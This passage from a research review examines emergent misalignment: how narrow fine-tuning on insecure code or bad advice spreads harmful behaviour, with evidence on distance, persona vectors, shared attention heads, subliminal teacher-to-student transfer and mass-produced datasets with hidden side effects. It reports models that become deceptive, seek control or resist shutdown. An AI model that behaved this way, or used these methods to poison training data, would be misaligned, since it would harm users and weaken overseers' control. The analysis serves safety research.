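The researchers also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting, which exaggerates the figure somewhat. The correlation appeared across many layers, so this choice probably affects how strong it looks more than whether it appears at all. The choice of distance measure can matter more. For a Gemma model trained on insecure code, harmfulness fell as cosine distance increased but rose as straight-line distance increased. This model's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length.

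Harmful behaviour might also fade with distance because the more distant prompts are less open-ended. A request for a poem gives the model more freedom than a request to translate a sentence, and so more opportunity to do harm. For the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 settings, the more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that left more room for them. But open-endedness can't be the whole explanation, because harmfulness also fell with distance after training on the insecure-code dataset, which showed no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

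As a control, the researchers prompted the original models to be harmful whatever the question, either by telling them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They then tested these models on all 2,000 prompts. The table gives the correlation between distance from the insecure-code data and harmfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
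| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that only fine-tuning produces a clear decline with distance. This is true of the averages, but the average of −0.08 for models told to be evil combines two strong correlations with opposite signs. In Olmo, the instruction alone produced as strong a decline as fine-tuning did, so the prompts themselves may explain the decline in the fine-tuned version. The other three models support the conclusion.

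The harmfulness ratings are also uncertain. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers, and about the same correlation with two other language models' scores on 1,000 answers. Random rating errors would weaken the measured correlation between harmfulness and distance, but overrating harm on certain kinds of prompt could strengthen it.

### Changes of format and wording

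The same researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. They also turned a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which also causes emergent misalignment, into code. For example, a question about favourite music became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music. On the eight original questions, the code versions produced less misalignment than the advice versions for every model and dataset, with an average reduction of 52.5 per cent.

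This fits the law if the code versions are further from those conversational questions. However, the rewriting may have changed more than the format. In the researchers' example, the insecure code contains a flawed line without comment, while the advice version makes the disregard for security explicit by adding that fixing the flaw would be needless fuss.

Distance predicted harmfulness poorly when the changes to a question were small. The researchers added a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions, which hardly affected their meaning, and generated 30 answers to each version. Average harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions of the same question, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero for these changes and ranged from −0.23 to 0.07 for paraphrases.

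A direction fitted to the models' behaviour did better. If φ(x) is the original model's representation of prompt x and μ is the centroid of the training data, the predicted harmfulness is

(φ(x) − μ)·v

The researchers chose *v* to predict harmfulness on the 822 prompts, then tested it on the reworded questions. Its correlation with harmfulness was 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Unlike cosine distance to a centroid, *v* can give some directions more weight than others. But finding *v* requires ratings of the fine-tuned model's answers, so a developer could not use it to decide whether to fine-tune.

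### Patterns in the earlier activations

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict its behaviour afterwards. They measured how strongly each test prompt's activations lined up with 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict the prompt's alignment score after fine-tuning from these measurements. The linear model explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores on prompts left out of the fitting.

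That is much more than the roughly 5 per cent for a single distance, but the comparison puts distance at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues averaged each score over 50 or 100 answers, which removes much of the noise, and they fitted 150 weights to the fine-tuned models' scores.

A second analysis comes closer to testing the law. For each test prompt, the researchers measured how much of its representation lay in the main directions used by the training prompts. They then checked how well the changes in the training prompts' representations after fine-tuning could account for the change in the test prompt's. Test prompts with more overlap changed more like the training prompts did. In a middle layer, a curve that rose and then levelled off explained 84 per cent of the variance, compared with 3 per cent when they measured overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the same kind of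 curve explained only 26 per cent.

These results are good evidence that similarity determines how representations change, though similar changes may not make answers equally harmful. The activation analyses also cover only two closely related Qwen models.

Some of the harmful behaviour may be a return to how the pre-trained model behaved before any safety training. In tests on larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the pre-trained model's scores. Distance from the fine-tuning data would not capture this part of the harm.

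### Subject and task

The distance between two prompts reflects differences in both subject and task. Askin and colleagues separated the two with a grid of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful responses and tested it on all 12.

Harm spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks, and was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. A model trained to give harmful medical tutoring would therefore be a bigger risk in financial tutoring than in medical summaries. Harm also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user directly what to do.

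They repeated the experiment in an artificial language that let them control similarity of subject and similarity of task. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden steps. The subject determines which sequences can occur, and the task determines which steps belong in the answer. For example, the "aligned" answer to one task is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first. Misaligned answers spread more when either the subject or the task was more similar, but similarity of task had the larger effect. This is consistent with the spread declining with distance in both subject and task, but at different rates, much as colour and shape influenced the maze agents unequally.

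Results from repairing the models fit the law less well. Askin and colleagues retrained harmful models on good responses from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced harmful answers to near zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused the problem. If the effect of training always faded with distance, good examples from a distant task should have reduced harmful answers less. This may be because repair only has to restore behaviour the model had already learned well.

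### The strength and location of learning

The spread of a behaviour also depends on how strongly the model learned it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models under many settings and compared how often each showed the trained behaviour on the training subject and on other subjects. The two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

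Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so this is the same kind of line as in *Accuracy on the Line*. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of questions on the training subject gives them to 31 per cent on the new subject. If it gives unsafe answers to 90 per cent on the training subject, it gives them to 61 per cent on the new one.

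For each of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line explained at least 90 per cent of the variance across all five models. Predictions for a model left out of the fitting were less accurate, explaining a median of 67 per cent of the variance for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophantic ones. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. The distance between two subjects might help to predict where their line lies, but predicting the amount of harm also requires the rate on the training subject.

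The line for a pair of subjects also depends on the behaviour and on which layers are trained. In these tests, sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whereas unsafe advice became less common. In all ten pairs of subjects tested for unsafe advice, the line was shallower when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, updating the last layers let less of it spread. The original model and the data were the same in both cases, so a distance calculated before fine-tuning could not have predicted the difference.

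### A shared persona or direction

A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency the model already has, such as an evil character learned from human writing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes three versions of it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, and found "misaligned persona" features they could use to steer the harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations under evil and kind instructions, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model along the resulting "persona vectors". Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

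Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice and ranked its attention heads, which move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model greatly reduced harmful answers:

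| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Although this test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, it is causal evidence that the three versions share part of a mechanism. However, all three datasets consist of advice, so they are also close together on the distance account.

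The shared direction is much less apparent across formats. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also reports that the Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Emergent misalignment probably does not always come from the same direction.

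Moderate versions of the two accounts are compatible. Suppose fine-tuning moves the representation of a prompt x by k(x)·*v*, where *v* points towards harmful answers and k(x) measures how much the prompt has in common with the training prompts. Then *v* would determine what kind of behaviour appears, and k(x) would determine how strongly. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this model, because fine-tuning moved the representations of training and test prompts in broadly shared directions, more consistently where the prompts overlapped.

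The accounts conflict in their extreme forms. If fine-tuning switched the model to an evil character on every prompt, harmfulness would not fall with distance from the training data. But distance doesn't explain why examples of insecure code lead to violent suggestions instead of just more bad code. To explain that, we need an account of what the model associates with the examples.

### Different kinds of misalignment

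Domingues and colleagues cite the observation that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. One evil character would not easily explain this difference either, and the usual single score for misalignment does not distinguish between the two patterns.

To separate them, Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they measured the increase in its rate as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model's rate of deception rises from 20 to 60 per cent, for example, the score is 0.5. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and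 these models showed almost no increase.

The eight original questions measured the overall amount of misalignment reasonably well, but not its kind. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on those questions across the models, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, the largest difference between the two models on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. A smooth decline in average harmfulness could therefore hide behaviours that fade at very different rates.

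The effect also varied greatly between models trained on the same data, with an average increase of 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's increase may be due to capability failure, since its scores also fell by about seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's increase may have been so small because their fine-tuning method left the main information-mixing parts of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged.

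They trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. Its experiments reproduced emergent misalignment, but the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The paper suggests that some reported cases may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. If so, a curve measured for one dataset may not apply to a slightly different one.

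### Forecasts before training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning a model before doing it. They used datasets that look harmless but give a model a preference for something, such as pandas. A keyword search and a language model that read the data both detected nothing, which is unsurprising because people and language models had already filtered out anything that seemed related to the preference.

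Their own method averages the original model's final-token representations of the training examples, which gives a vector much like the centroid used to measure distance. But they add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations and see how its answer to a test question changes. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Preferred item | Rate before fine-tuning | Rate after fine-tuning | Predicted rate |
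| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are fairly close, the third greatly underestimates the effect, and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues chose the multiple that gave the best result instead of fixing it in advance, so these are not true forecasts.

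They also predicted how four datasets would affect the rate of unsafe answers. All four raised it, as predicted. However, they had predicted larger increases from two sets of ordinary instructions than from secure or insecure code, and both sets of code raised the rate more. Secure code had the largest effect, raising the rate from 40.75 to 47.85 per cent.

Askin and colleagues describe a case in which distance from a model's own training data would be a particularly misleading guide to where it is harmful. They made a "teacher" model harmful on one combination of subject and task, then trained a "student" to imitate it on harmless prompts, such as maths problems. The student became harmful too. Changing the student's prompts affected how much harm it inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the harm was strongest on.

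Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours. Each has about 150 examples. One dataset contains ordinary questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

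Machine learning researchers read some of these datasets and tried to predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time, while guessing would have given 50 per cent because many datasets cause several behaviours. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its ability, because it often answered that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down, a side effect of 67 per cent of the datasets in the study. When only the behaviour each search had aimed for counted as correct, the language model scored 57 per cent and the researchers 21 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

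These datasets would be a demanding test for distance measures, which would have to identify which behaviour changes as well as where. Ye and colleagues searched for surprising cases, so the datasets are not a representative sample of training data. Some of the effects also didn't recur when they trained a model again.

Most of the effects carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. The share was 84 per cent for side effects that language models could predict from the text, but 53 per cent for those that none of them predicted. The unpredicted effects may therefore depend more on how a particular model represents the data. A distance calculated inside that model could capture this dependence, which a reader could not detect from the text.
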